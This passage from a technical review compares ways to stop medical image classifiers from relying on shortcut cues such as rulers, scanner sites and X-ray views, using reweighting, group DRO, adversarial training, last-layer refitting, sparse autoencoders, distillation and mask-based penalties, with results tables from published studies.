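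These methods do not require knowing where the cue is, so they can address diffuse cues such as scanner noise. But each combination of cues and class forms a separate group, so the number of groups doubles with every extra yes/no cue. Five such cues and two classes make 64 groups, and 200 images would average about three per group. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) similarly warns that resampling is unlikely to scale to many hospitals and that some datasets are too small for it.

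### Five discordant images

Suppose a dataset has 50 images of melanomas with a ruler, 50 of moles without one, three of melanomas without a ruler, and two of moles with one. Discarding images until the four groups are equal leaves two in each, and no network could learn to recognise melanoma from eight images.

Giving each discordant image a weight of 20 keeps the other images. The five then count as much as the remaining 100:

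weighted loss = [sum of the losses on 100 usual images + 20 × sum of the losses on 5 discordant images] / 200

Predicting from the ruler alone is right on half of the total weight and wrong on the other half, so it does no better than guessing. At first, this formula pushes the network away from the ruler. But the network can also memorise the five discordant images, which brings their losses close to zero even after multiplying by 20. A network that does this and follows the ruler everywhere else has the same weighted loss as one that recognises melanoma. The large weight may even speed up memorisation, because each discordant image changes the network 20 times as much as an ordinary one.

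Reweighting therefore needs strong regularisation, such as penalising large weights inside the network or stopping training early, to limit how closely the network can fit individual images. If the network cannot memorise the five images, their losses stay high, and the weight of 20 continues to push it towards features that also work on them. Regularisation alone would not be enough, because without the extra weight the five images make up less than 5% of the average loss, and the network could get them wrong with little effect on that average. The need for strong regularisation fits the earlier finding by Sagawa and colleagues that very large models did badly on the worst group even when the rare groups had extra weight.

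Even with both, five images contain little information. If one is mislabeled, the error counts 20 times. The two moles with rulers may also share an irrelevant detail, such as a hair, that the network could use instead.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Reweighting fixes the weights before training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts them during training, according to which group is doing worst. The aim is to find the network settings θ that minimise the highest average loss in any group:

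minimise over θ: max over groups g of [average loss in group g]

In practice, each group has a weight q, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, the algorithm multiplies each weight by an amount that depends on the group's loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and trains the network on the weighted sum:

new q for group g ∝ old q × exp(η × loss in group g)

training loss = sum over groups of (q × loss in the group)

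The number η controls how fast the weights move. Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 25%, η is 0.1, and the losses remain constant for ten steps:

| Group | Loss | Weight after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, ruler | 0.1 | 11% |
| Melanoma, no ruler | 1.5 | 45% |
| Mole, ruler | 1.2 | 33% |
| Mole, no ruler | 0.1 | 11% |

The two groups on which the ruler misleads now have most of the weight. As the network improves on them, their losses fall and the weights shift more slowly. This method too fails when the network memorises a group, because the group's loss is then low and it no longer gains weight. The 2019 paper that introduced group DRO for neural networks is subtitled "On the importance of regularization for worst-case generalization".

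Delzer and Bender found that group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better than retraining the last layer, probably because it can change the whole network and uses all the training data. On one version of an artificial dataset, the network at first misclassified nearly all the rare images. With group DRO, it classified about half of them correctly but became less accurate on the common groups.

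With very small groups, the weights may mostly reflect noise, since the average loss over two images can depend on a single odd picture. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the group weights closer to equal. In one comparison on CT scans from several centres, the mean F1 score was 0.835 with this penalty and 0.804 with an ordinary weighted loss. But at another strength of the penalty the score was only 0.726, so the method needs careful tuning, which is difficult on a small dataset. The penalty acts only on the group weights, so it does not stop the network from memorising images.

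Reweighting cannot help with a group that is missing from the training data. If every melanoma image contains a ruler, there are no images of melanomas without rulers to weight more heavily.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses a second network, called the adversary, to check whether the classifier's output contains information about the cue. Janizek and colleagues applied it to a pneumonia classifier trained on 191,229 X-rays from CheXpert. In this collection, pneumonia was almost twice as common in back-to-front X-rays (3.9%) as in front-to-back ones (2.1%), whereas the opposite is usually true at other hospitals.

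The adversary receives only the classifier's pneumonia score and learns to predict the view from it. The two networks have these losses:

adversary's loss = average of −log p(view | score)

classifier's loss = average of −log p(diagnosis | image) − λ × adversary's loss

Because of the minus sign before λ, the classifier's loss falls when the adversary's loss rises. If the score contains no information about the view and both views are equally common, the adversary can do no better than assign each a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. The researchers set λ to 1 and alternated between training the adversary on the whole dataset and training the classifier on a single small batch.

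After this training, the adversary could no longer predict the view from the pneumonia score well above chance. The researchers then tested the classifier on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from another hospital, and compared it with other methods. The AUCs are averages over three runs.

| Method | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial training | 0.747 | 0.739 |
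| View as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Discarding images | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Reweighting | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Adversarial training gave the best result at the new hospital but a lower score on CheXpert, so a developer relying on an ordinary held-out test would have rejected it. Discarding removed 35% of the training images, which may explain why it did worse than standard training. The poor result for reweighting is harder to explain, because the weights were mild. A pneumonia image had a weight of about 1.1 if it was front-to-back and 0.6 if it was back-to-front. The way the researchers drew the weighted samples may have contributed.

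The method can be used without knowing where the cue is and without images from the new hospital, but it can remove useful information. If pneumonia really is more common in one group, an accurate score will differ between the groups, and the adversary penalises that difference. The problem is worst when the cue and the disease always occur together, because a perfect diagnosis would then reveal the cue, and the penalty would push the classifier away from the right answer. With only a few hundred images, the adversary may also be too poorly trained to detect a cue that the classifier still uses.

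### Comparisons of several methods

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compared oversampling, adversarial training and methods that divide the network's internal description of an image into two parts. One part predicts the disease and the other predicts the cue. A penalty discourages any statistical link between them:

total loss = average of the two prediction losses + λ × dependence between the parts

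One measure of the dependence between the parts is distance correlation, which is zero only if they are independent. Another is an estimate of their mutual information, which is how much information each part gives about the other.

The networks learned to detect effusion on chest X-rays and drusen (deposits under the retina) on eye scans. The shortcut cue was the patient's sex on the X-rays and a filter that altered fine detail throughout the image on the eye scans. Cue and disease matched in 95% of the training images. The table shows the AUC on test images where this link was absent or reversed.

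| Method | Effusion, no link | Effusion, link reversed | Drusen, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Oversampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial training and oversampling | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

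On the X-rays, simple oversampling did almost as well as the best methods and was among the fastest to train, but adding distance correlation gave better results on the eye scans. Oversampling also left more information about sex in the part of the network that detects effusion. A simple classifier could predict sex from that part with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% after adding distance correlation, although the two methods had almost the same AUC for effusion.

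Oversampling may have done better here than reweighting did for Janizek and colleagues partly because the link was much stronger, so there was more to correct. The researchers also drew their training sets from large datasets of 100,014 X-rays and 59,756 eye scans, so even 5% of the images supplied far more discordant examples than a small project has. The results do not show that oversampling works with only five such examples.

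Kina and Petersen propose correcting for how common the disease is among images with and without the cue. Their training methods performed better than all the others they compared on chest X-rays with drains. Like the other methods that change the balance, theirs need a record of whether each training image contains the cue.

Corrections that work on the original data may not work elsewhere. A 2023 workshop paper, *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift*, applied five corrections to classifiers that might use patients' demographic details as shortcuts. They reduced differences between demographic groups on the original dataset, but often did not at five external hospitals.

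In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, using standard training, resampling, group DRO, two forms of adversarial training, and a method that averages the network's weights during training. They compared how often the models missed disease in different groups of patients. With standard training, the rate of missed cardiomegaly differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap with little loss of AUC.

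The researchers then checked whether models with small gaps on MIMIC-CXR also had small gaps on external data. For effusion and age, the correlation was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that seemed fairest on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on external data. Five of the 16 combinations of disease and attribute had a negative correlation. The AUC transferred much more consistently than the gaps did.

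Adversarial training had the smallest average gaps between groups on external data. Choosing the model whose internal representation contained the least information about the attribute also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. But a small gap does not guarantee good diagnosis, because a model can also achieve one by doing worse on every group. Yang and colleagues found that fairer models sometimes had lower precision and less accurate probabilities. They also note that some attributes, such as sex in breast cancer, directly affect the risk of disease, so removing all reliance on them would be a mistake.

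## Pretraining, distillation and ordinary regularisation

Developers who train on a few hundred images usually rely on regularisation to limit memorisation. Regularisation favours simpler rules but does not steer the network towards the disease, and a rule based on a ruler in the image is often simpler than one based on the lesion. To target the shortcut more directly, developers can start from a network trained on other images, refit or edit the network's last layers, or train the network to imitate a second one trained only on images without the shortcut.

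### What ordinary regularisers do

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

training loss = average loss + λ × sum of squared weights

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay favours features that already produce a strong signal inside the network, because these need only small weights. Suppose a ruler produces a signal of 5 and a melanoma's irregular border produces a signal of 1. To raise the score by 2, the network needs a weight of 0.4 on the ruler or 2 on the border. The squares of these weights are 0.16 and 4, so the penalty for relying on the border is 25 times as large.

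Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any single unit. It can still depend on the ruler if several units respond to it.

Early stopping ends training when the validation loss stops improving. The network may already rely on the ruler by then, and the validation loss will not reveal this if the ruler is linked to the label in the validation set too.

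Augmentation randomly changes the training images, such as by flipping or rotating them. It weakens a shortcut only if the changes disrupt the shortcut cue more than the signs of disease.

### How much they reduce shortcut use

Boland and colleagues measured these effects in their experiments with planted cues. All their networks used weight decay and early stopping. Their validation set was better than most developers can obtain, because the cue appeared equally often in both classes. The researchers also tested rotations and flips, CutOut (which blanks out part of an image), MixUp (which blends two images and their labels) and CutMix (which replaces part of one image with part of another).

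The table shows results for skin images when the cue matched the label in 95% of the training data. Each figure is the difference between the share of malignant lesions detected when the cue matched the label and the share detected when it did not.

| Added to weight decay and early stopping | Noise | Square, fixed position | Square, random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
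| MixUp | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| CutOut | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| CutMix | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Rotations and flips | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.55 |

None of the augmentations helped much with noise, since a rotated or blended noisy image is still noisy. CutMix did well against the squares, probably because it moves some of them into images of the other class. Rotations and flips worked best on the fixed square in skin images, but on chest X-rays they only reduced the gap from 0.91 to 0.78.

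Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, studied weight decay on photographs of faces in which hair colour correlated with gender. The best weight decay setting raised worst-group accuracy by about five percentage points over no weight decay. But when they refitted only the last layer on balanced data, the network trained without weight decay did best. Weight decay had made the last layer rely less on the gender cue, but had not improved the features it received.

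Augmentation can also make those features worse. Randomly erasing blocks of bird photographs lowered worst-group accuracy, even after refitting. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a block can easily cover the whole bird but rarely covers the background, which was the shortcut. Erasing could likewise hide a small lesion but leave much of a long ruler beside it visible.

Weight decay can also affect the results of other corrections. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) used skin images with planted cues to test methods that penalise reliance on the wrong region. For four of the methods, worst-group accuracy depended on the weight decay but not on how many images had region masks. A developer who changes both at once could therefore credit the wrong one for a change in accuracy.

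### Starting from a pretrained network

Pretraining means training a network on a large dataset before using it for the target task. The developer can then fine-tune all its weights on the small dataset, or freeze them and train only a new final layer. With ResNet-50, that layer has 2,049 parameters for a two-class diagnosis, compared with more than 20 million in the whole network.

Freezing does not prevent memorisation, however. ResNet-50 describes each image with 2,048 numbers, and a weighted sum of that many numbers can fit almost any labels for only 200 images. The final layer can also use the ruler if the frozen features encode it.

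The pretraining task may affect how strongly they do. Palepu and Beam trained a network to match chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, expecting it to ignore marks that the reports do not describe. They stamped symbols on 90% of the X-rays, and the symbols indicated the correct diagnoses on 90% of the stamped images. They also trained a standard classifier on the same stamped images, using the diagnoses as labels. Then they fine-tuned both networks on 1% of CheXpert, about 2,200 X-rays without symbols. The average AUCs over five diagnoses were:

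| Test images | Trained on labels | Trained on reports |
|---|---|---|
| No symbols | 0.814 | 0.804 |
| Correct symbols | 0.992 | 0.897 |
| Misleading symbols | 0.012 | 0.648 |

Further training on 2,200 clean images hardly reduced the standard classifier's reliance on the symbols. The network trained on reports relied on them much less, but misleading symbols still lowered its AUC by about 0.16. It also performed worse than the standard classifier when the researchers repeated the experiment without stamping any training images, with an AUC of 0.812 compared with 0.867.

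Reports do describe some cues, such as chest drains, so training on text may not discourage a network from using them. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested several networks trained on images and text, and all of them detected pneumothorax better when a drain was present. As in the earlier drain study, this may be only because the patients with drains had larger collapses.

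### Site and scanner in foundation models

Foundation models are networks pretrained on very large collections for use in many tasks. Their frozen features usually reveal where an image came from. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested three versions of a brain-scan network on 546 people from six sites. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simple classifier scored 0.95 at identifying the site from the features of a network pretrained on brain scans. It scored 0.96 using the same network with random weights and 0.95 using the scans themselves, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points, so pretraining had neither created nor removed the information about the site.

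Features that reveal which site an image came from do not necessarily cause errors at new sites. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, compared eight ways of turning brain scans into features, using 17 public datasets. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the type of MRI scan, which is easier than diagnosis. Within a dataset, balanced accuracy was 84% to 97%. When they trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one, it fell to between 44% and 55% for six of the eight methods. The other two, both networks pretrained on many organs and kinds of scan, scored 72% and 69%. The network that scored 72% also revealed the source dataset most clearly of the eight.

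Luu and Tuchinov found that the features usually separated the scan types in a different direction in each dataset, so a boundary that worked for 16 datasets was wrong for the next. They tried four ways of removing the trace of the dataset, and none significantly improved the results for any of the eight. Pretraining on brain scans alone was not significantly better than using random weights. The study used only frozen features, so fine-tuning might give different results.

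The evidence of harm is more direct in pathology, where hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models, all of which strongly encoded which hospital an image came from. Classifiers built on their features tended to confuse a cancer with other cancer types from the same hospital. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) varied how strongly hospital and diagnosis were linked in the training data. Across models and datasets, accuracy fell steadily as the link grew stronger.

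Further training can reduce this problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the robustness index rose by 0.05 to 0.37 for every model tested. The index is higher when images with similar features tend to share a tissue type rather than a hospital.

Small projects should also compare a foundation model with a simpler network. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) found that the benefits reported for frozen brain-imaging models did not reliably extend to small, clinically different groups of patients.

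### Refitting the last layer

Last-layer retraining tries to use what a network has learned about the disease even though it follows a shortcut:

1. Train the network as usual on the biased data.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Collect a small set with equal numbers of images for each combination of label and cue.
4. Run these images through the network and record the features z₁, z₂, … that reach the last layer.
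5. Fit a new last layer, score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b, to the balanced set.

In the balanced set, the cue no longer predicts the label, so the new weights should favour features of the disease. On the bird photographs, Izmailov and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 69% to 91% this way, about the same as with group DRO. But the method often brought little improvement on chest X-rays with drains.

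Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on skin images in which only benign lesions had coloured patches. They trained on 14,445 benign and 1,914 malignant images, then refitted the last layer on 60 images from each of the four groups. To create malignant images with patches, they pasted patches in. The accuracies were:

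| Group | Original | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The worst group improved by 21 points, but the classifier misclassified many more benign lesions without patches as malignant. Both changes may be mostly due to correcting the shortage of malignant images, which made up 12% of the original training set and half of the balanced one. The original classifier detected about the same share of cancers with and without a pasted patch, so the patch probably didn't cause most of its misses.

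The high accuracy on patched images after refitting could reflect a new shortcut. The benign images had real patches and the malignant ones had pasted patches, so the new layer may have learned to tell real patches from pasted ones.

Le and colleagues also found that some of the features the new layer kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. Refitting the last layer cannot separate the two signals, because it can only change the weight of the whole feature.

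### Muting features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixed features. It is a small network that converts an image's features z into a longer list of numbers h, most of them near zero, and then rebuilds the original features from that list. Its loss rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises large numbers in the list:

loss = average over images of [squared difference between z and rebuilt z + λ × sum of |hⱼ|]

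The network can use only a few of the numbers for each image, so each number tends to represent something more specific, such as a patch or a type of border.

In April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed using a sparse autoencoder to correct a classifier without retraining it. They trained the autoencoder on the classifier's features, then measured how strongly each number in its encoding correlated with the cue. They zeroed the 1% with the highest correlations, rebuilt the features and passed them to the classifier's original last layer.

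They tested the method on skin images with coloured patches. The table shows accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch for different numbers of labelled images per group. Without correction, accuracy was 33.5% for ResNet50 and 38.6% for AlexNet, an older network.

| Network and method | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, last-layer retraining | 20.6% | 30.3% | 58.4% | 73.0% |
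| ResNet50, sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| AlexNet, last-layer retraining | 47.0% | 52.2% | 58.4% | 66.1% |
| AlexNet, sparse autoencoder | 52.8% | 54.1% | 56.5% | 58.9% |

With 25 images per group, ResNet50 did worse after last-layer retraining than with no correction, while the autoencoder more than doubled its accuracy on this group. The gain was much smaller on AlexNet, perhaps because its patch signals were harder to separate.

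The method also worked with 25 benign images with a patch and 25 without, giving 74.3% on ResNet50 and 51.6% on AlexNet, so it does not need malignant images with the cue, which may not exist. The researchers trained the autoencoder on features from the whole training set and did not test whether a few hundred images are enough. They also did not report a control in which they muted numbers chosen at random.

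Labelling images for the shortcut cue may become easier. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model to rate each of an autoencoder's features from 0 (evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a drain, image border or other cue), based on the regions of chest X-rays where the feature is strongest.

### Correcting only when the cue is present

Another way to edit a classifier is to find the direction in which its features change when an image contains the cue, and remove the difference. If a is the image's list of features and v is the direction, with length 1, then

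corrected a = a − v × [v · (a − average features of images without the cue)]

Suppose the cue is a bright reflection on the skin. If an image measures 6 along the reflection direction and images without reflections average 1, the correction subtracts 5. But an image of pale skin may measure 4 without any reflection. The correction would then subtract 3, which could remove useful information.

How accurately the direction v is estimated depends on the method. In *From Hope to Safety* (2024), Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues added cues to images and compared the average change in one network's features with several estimates of v. An estimate based on correlation had a similarity of over 0.9 to that change, where 1 is a perfect match, while estimates from classifiers trained to detect the cue scored below 0.6.

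Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, tried to limit the damage by correcting only some images. One version corrects an image only if a detector finds the cue, and another only if the classifier predicts a diagnosis linked to the cue. They tested both on ISIC 2019, correcting for plasters, skin markings and reflections, and measured accuracy on images without these cues and on images with added reflections.

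| Correction | ResNet18, no cue | ResNet18, reflection | VGG16, no cue | VGG16, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 50.1% | 79.5% | 20.1% |
| Always | 61.0% | 45.1% | 63.8% | 56.8% |
| When the detector finds a cue | 83.0% | 46.2% | 79.2% | 27.6% |
| When the predicted diagnosis is linked to a cue | 83.3% | 59.5% | 78.2% | 47.7% |

Using the detector avoided nearly all the harm to images without cues, but it did little for images with reflections and made ResNet18 slightly worse on them. Bareeva and colleagues note that the correction is not applied when the detector misses a cue. Using the predicted diagnosis worked better on both networks, but accuracy on images with reflections remained far below accuracy on ordinary images.

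### Teaching the intermediate layers

Boland and colleagues instead change how the network learns. They use distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match the predictions of a "teacher". They fine-tuned the teacher on 20% of the training images, which they kept free of the planted cue. The student learned from the other 80%, in which the cue was linked to the label. For skin images, the teacher had 224 and the student 896. For pneumothorax, the full training set had 2,914 X-rays from CheXpert.

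Both networks had linear probes attached to their intermediate layers, which predict the diagnosis from the information available at that depth. The student's loss compares its probes with the teacher's:

student's loss = usual loss on the labels + sum over layers of D(student's prediction, teacher's prediction)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical. If the teacher's probe gives a 70% probability of disease, D is 0.20 when the student's probe gives 95% and 0.006 when it gives 75%. The researchers gave every term a weight of 1 and also compared the networks' final predictions. After each pass through the data, they froze the student and refitted its probes.

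The probes are useful because, as described earlier, noise made the network overconfident from its first layers, and squares mostly in later ones. A student that relies on either kind of cue becomes more confident than the teacher at some depth, and the loss penalises this.

The table shows results on skin images when the cue always matched the label in training. As before, the gaps are differences in malignant lesions caught.

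| Training | Gap, noise | Gap, fixed square | AUC, noise | AUC, fixed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted cue | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Standard, with the cue | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Teacher, final prediction only | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Teacher, final prediction and five layers | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Teacher trained only on everyday photographs | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
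| Penalty on confidence, no teacher | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Matching only the final predictions left most of the shortcut in place. Also matching five intermediate layers nearly eliminated it, and matching all 17 gave similar results. The method also worked well for squares on chest X-rays, but a gap of 0.38 remained for noise. On X-rays from another hospital, the students' AUCs were 0.73 to 0.76, compared with 0.46 to 0.69 for standard training with the cue and 0.74 for training without it.

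The last row is a comparison without a teacher, in which the researchers pushed every probe towards 50%. This reduced the gap on skin images about as much as the teacher did and needed no clean data, so much of the benefit may come from discouraging early confidence. The teacher mainly improved AUC, especially for squares. The tables do not give the teacher's own AUC, so they do not show whether the student was better than the small clean classifier it learned from.

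Cleaning the teacher's data thoroughly is important. When 5% of the pneumothorax X-rays in the teacher's set contained noise or a fixed square, the student did noticeably worse, but when the squares were in random positions, even 15% made little difference. The main experiments also used validation images with no link between cue and label. In a test on artificial brain scans where the validation set had the same link as the training set, distillation reduced the gap but did not close it.

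### How much clean data each method needs

The amounts below come from the experiments and are not minimum requirements.

| Method | Images needed for the correction |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, dropout, early stopping, augmentation | None, but tuning them against a shortcut requires discordant validation images |
| Pretraining on reports | About 2,200 X-rays without symbols for fine-tuning |
| Last-layer retraining | 240 skin images, 60 from each group |
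| Sparse autoencoder | 50 benign skin images labelled for the cue, half of them with it |
| Correction triggered by a cue or diagnosis | Examples with and without each cue, which the developer can make by adding the cue to clean images |
| Distillation | 224 skin images without the cue; 56 still reduced reliance substantially |
| Penalty on confidence | None |

The collection of 200 skin images with rulers would not meet most of these requirements. Its two rare groups limit a balanced set for last-layer retraining to ten images per group, and ResNet50 got worse with 25. A teacher trained on equal numbers of ruler-free melanomas and moles would have 20 images, about a third of the smallest set that Boland and colleagues tried.

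To get enough examples for the autoencoder, the developer could paste rulers beside some of the 90 moles that lack one, although the autoencoder might then learn to detect the pasting. For distillation, the clean images can come from another hospital. Boland and colleagues trained a teacher on X-rays from a different collection. It still reduced the student's reliance on the cue, but needed considerably more images than a teacher trained on the student's own collection.

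## Penalising reliance on the wrong part of the image

Most of the corrections described so far use no information about where the disease is. If a developer has region masks for the training images, the training loss can include a penalty for relying on anything outside them:

training loss = classification loss + λ × reliance outside the mask

Penalising a classifier for relying on anything outside the lesion mask doesn't require a list of suspect cues. The penalty covers rulers, hospital tags and cues nobody has noticed, as long as they lie outside the mask. The methods differ mainly in how they measure reliance.

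### Shrinking gradients outside the mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR), measured it with input gradients:

RRR penalty = sum over pixels i outside the mask of [∂/∂xᵢ (log p₁ + log p₂ + …)]²

Here p₁, p₂, … are the predicted class probabilities. The penalty falls as the predictions become less sensitive to small changes in the background. The researchers chose to shrink gradients outside the mask instead of enlarging those inside it because a confident classifier often has small gradients even on relevant pixels, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

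With two classes, the expression in brackets simplifies. If p is the probability of disease and z is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), then

∂/∂xᵢ [log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p) × ∂z/∂xᵢ

The factor 1 − 2p is zero when p is 0.5, whatever part of the image the classifier relies on. The classifier can therefore lower the penalty either by ignoring the background or by becoming less certain. This may partly explain RRR's poor results in some later experiments.

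Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A standard network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested without squares. With the penalty, accuracy rose to about 96%. But the researchers already knew where the cue was and had marked the squares as the forbidden region.

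GradMask, which Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, designed for small medical datasets, penalises the gradient of the output for disease, ŷ₁:

GradMask penalty = √(sum over pixels i outside the mask of (∂ŷ₁/∂xᵢ)²)

A "contrast" version replaces ŷ₁ with |ŷ₁ − ŷ₀|, the difference between the outputs for disease and health. A background change that raises both outputs equally does not affect the diagnosis, so this version does not penalise the model for it.

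Both penalties can be close to zero even when a ruler already makes the classifier certain, which is the weakness of gradient maps described earlier.

### Comparing internal activations

ActDiff avoids gradients with respect to the image. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, proposed running each training image through the network twice, once as it is and once with the pixels outside the mask randomly rearranged. The penalty is the distance between the activations, the lists of numbers that the two versions produce in a late layer:

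ActDiff penalty = ‖a(image with shuffled background) − a(full image)‖

If a tag changes the activations, shuffling its pixels reverses that change, so the distance is large. The network can reduce the distance by building its features from the area inside the mask. Shuffling the pixels differently each time avoids leaving a consistent pattern.

Shuffling destroys shapes but keeps every pixel's brightness. A skin image with dark corners has just as many dark pixels afterwards, so ActDiff may not penalise a network that responds only to the amount of darkness around the lesion.

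### Results with 64 to 128 images

Simpson and colleagues tested the contrast version of GradMask on scans of four organs, using 20 seeds for each. The table gives the mean AUC and its standard deviation.

| Task | Training images | Without GradMask | With GradMask | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 128 | 0.809 ± 0.042 | 0.836 ± 0.017 | +0.027 |
| Pancreas tumour | 128 | 0.776 ± 0.019 | 0.783 ± 0.018 | +0.007 |
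| Heart | 64 | 0.864 ± 0.032 | 0.877 ± 0.031 | +0.013 |
| Brain tumour | 128 | 0.826 ± 0.026 | 0.798 ± 0.019 | −0.028 |

Simpson and colleagues describe these results as gains of 1% to 4%, although the AUC for brain tumours fell. All three gains are smaller than the standard deviation without GradMask. If the results were normally distributed, a developer who trained once with the penalty and once without it would see an improvement about 60% of the time on the pancreas and heart tasks, compared with 50% if the penalty had no effect.

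Averaging over 20 seeds makes smaller differences detectable. The standard error of the difference between two averages is

standard error = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 20)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. The liver gain is 2.7 times its standard error, but the pancreas and heart gains are only 1.2 and 1.3 times theirs, so they could easily be due to chance. The fall for brain tumours is 3.9 times its standard error, which makes it the clearest change in the table. GradMask also made the liver results more consistent between seeds.

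The researchers had tried training sets of 64 to 512 images and found the first signs of improvement at 64 to 128. Reporting results only for 64 to 128 images may make the method look better than it is. They also did not test on images from other hospitals, so the results concern overfitting more than shortcuts.

### A planted cue and 500 images

Viviano and colleagues, who included several of GradMask's developers, tested whether moving a network's heat maps onto the right region makes the network generalise better. They began by training a network to distinguish artificial images with one cross from those with two. In the 500 training images, the position of a small box in a bottom corner also indicated the answer. In the validation and test images, the box was in the opposite corner, so a network that relied on it would always be wrong.

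The standard network learned to rely on the box and had an AUC of 0. ActDiff solved the task, as did an adversarial method in which a second network is trained to detect from the activations whether the background has been shuffled. The adversarial method was harder to train. GradMask and RRR prevented the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and the network never reached the best performance. With all four methods, the average heat map moved away from the box.

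The researchers also trained a classifier without the penalty, using only images with shuffled backgrounds. Its training images contained no intact box, and it generalised well to full images, but its heat maps still highlighted the box. Filters that learn to detect the edges of crosses can also respond to the edges of a box, so a heat map can highlight a cue that the network never learned to link to the answer.

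### Site and view on real X-rays

The researchers then built two tasks from real chest X-rays. In the site task, networks learned to detect an enlarged heart from 5,542 images. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from the Spanish collection PadChest and 10% from an American one, with the reverse for healthy patients. The circular mask excluded the image edges, where the two sites differed visibly. In the view task, networks learned to detect pneumonia from 2,696 images, and 90% of the sick patients had the same X-ray view. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia. Both tasks reversed the link between disease and site or view in the validation and test images.

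To measure whether a map agreed with the mask, they kept as many of its brightest pixels as the mask contained and calculated

overlap = pixels in both the map and the mask / pixels in either

The table shows averages over ten seeds, with maps from integrated gradients.

| Training | Site, AUC | Site, overlap | View, AUC | View, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
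| Shuffled backgrounds only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Several methods improved the AUC, but not in proportion to the overlap between the saliency maps and the masks. On the site task, ActDiff improved the overlap most, while training on shuffled backgrounds gave the highest AUC but improved the overlap only slightly. On the view task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, although its maps overlapped with the masks even less than before. GradMask had one of the two highest overlaps on that task but did no better than guessing. Across individual training runs, AUC and overlap rose together on the artificial images but not on the X-rays.

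ActDiff's gain of 0.03 on the site task is no larger than the variation between seeds. The overlaps on the view task were all below 0.1, so none of the maps located pneumonia well, and their ranking means little.

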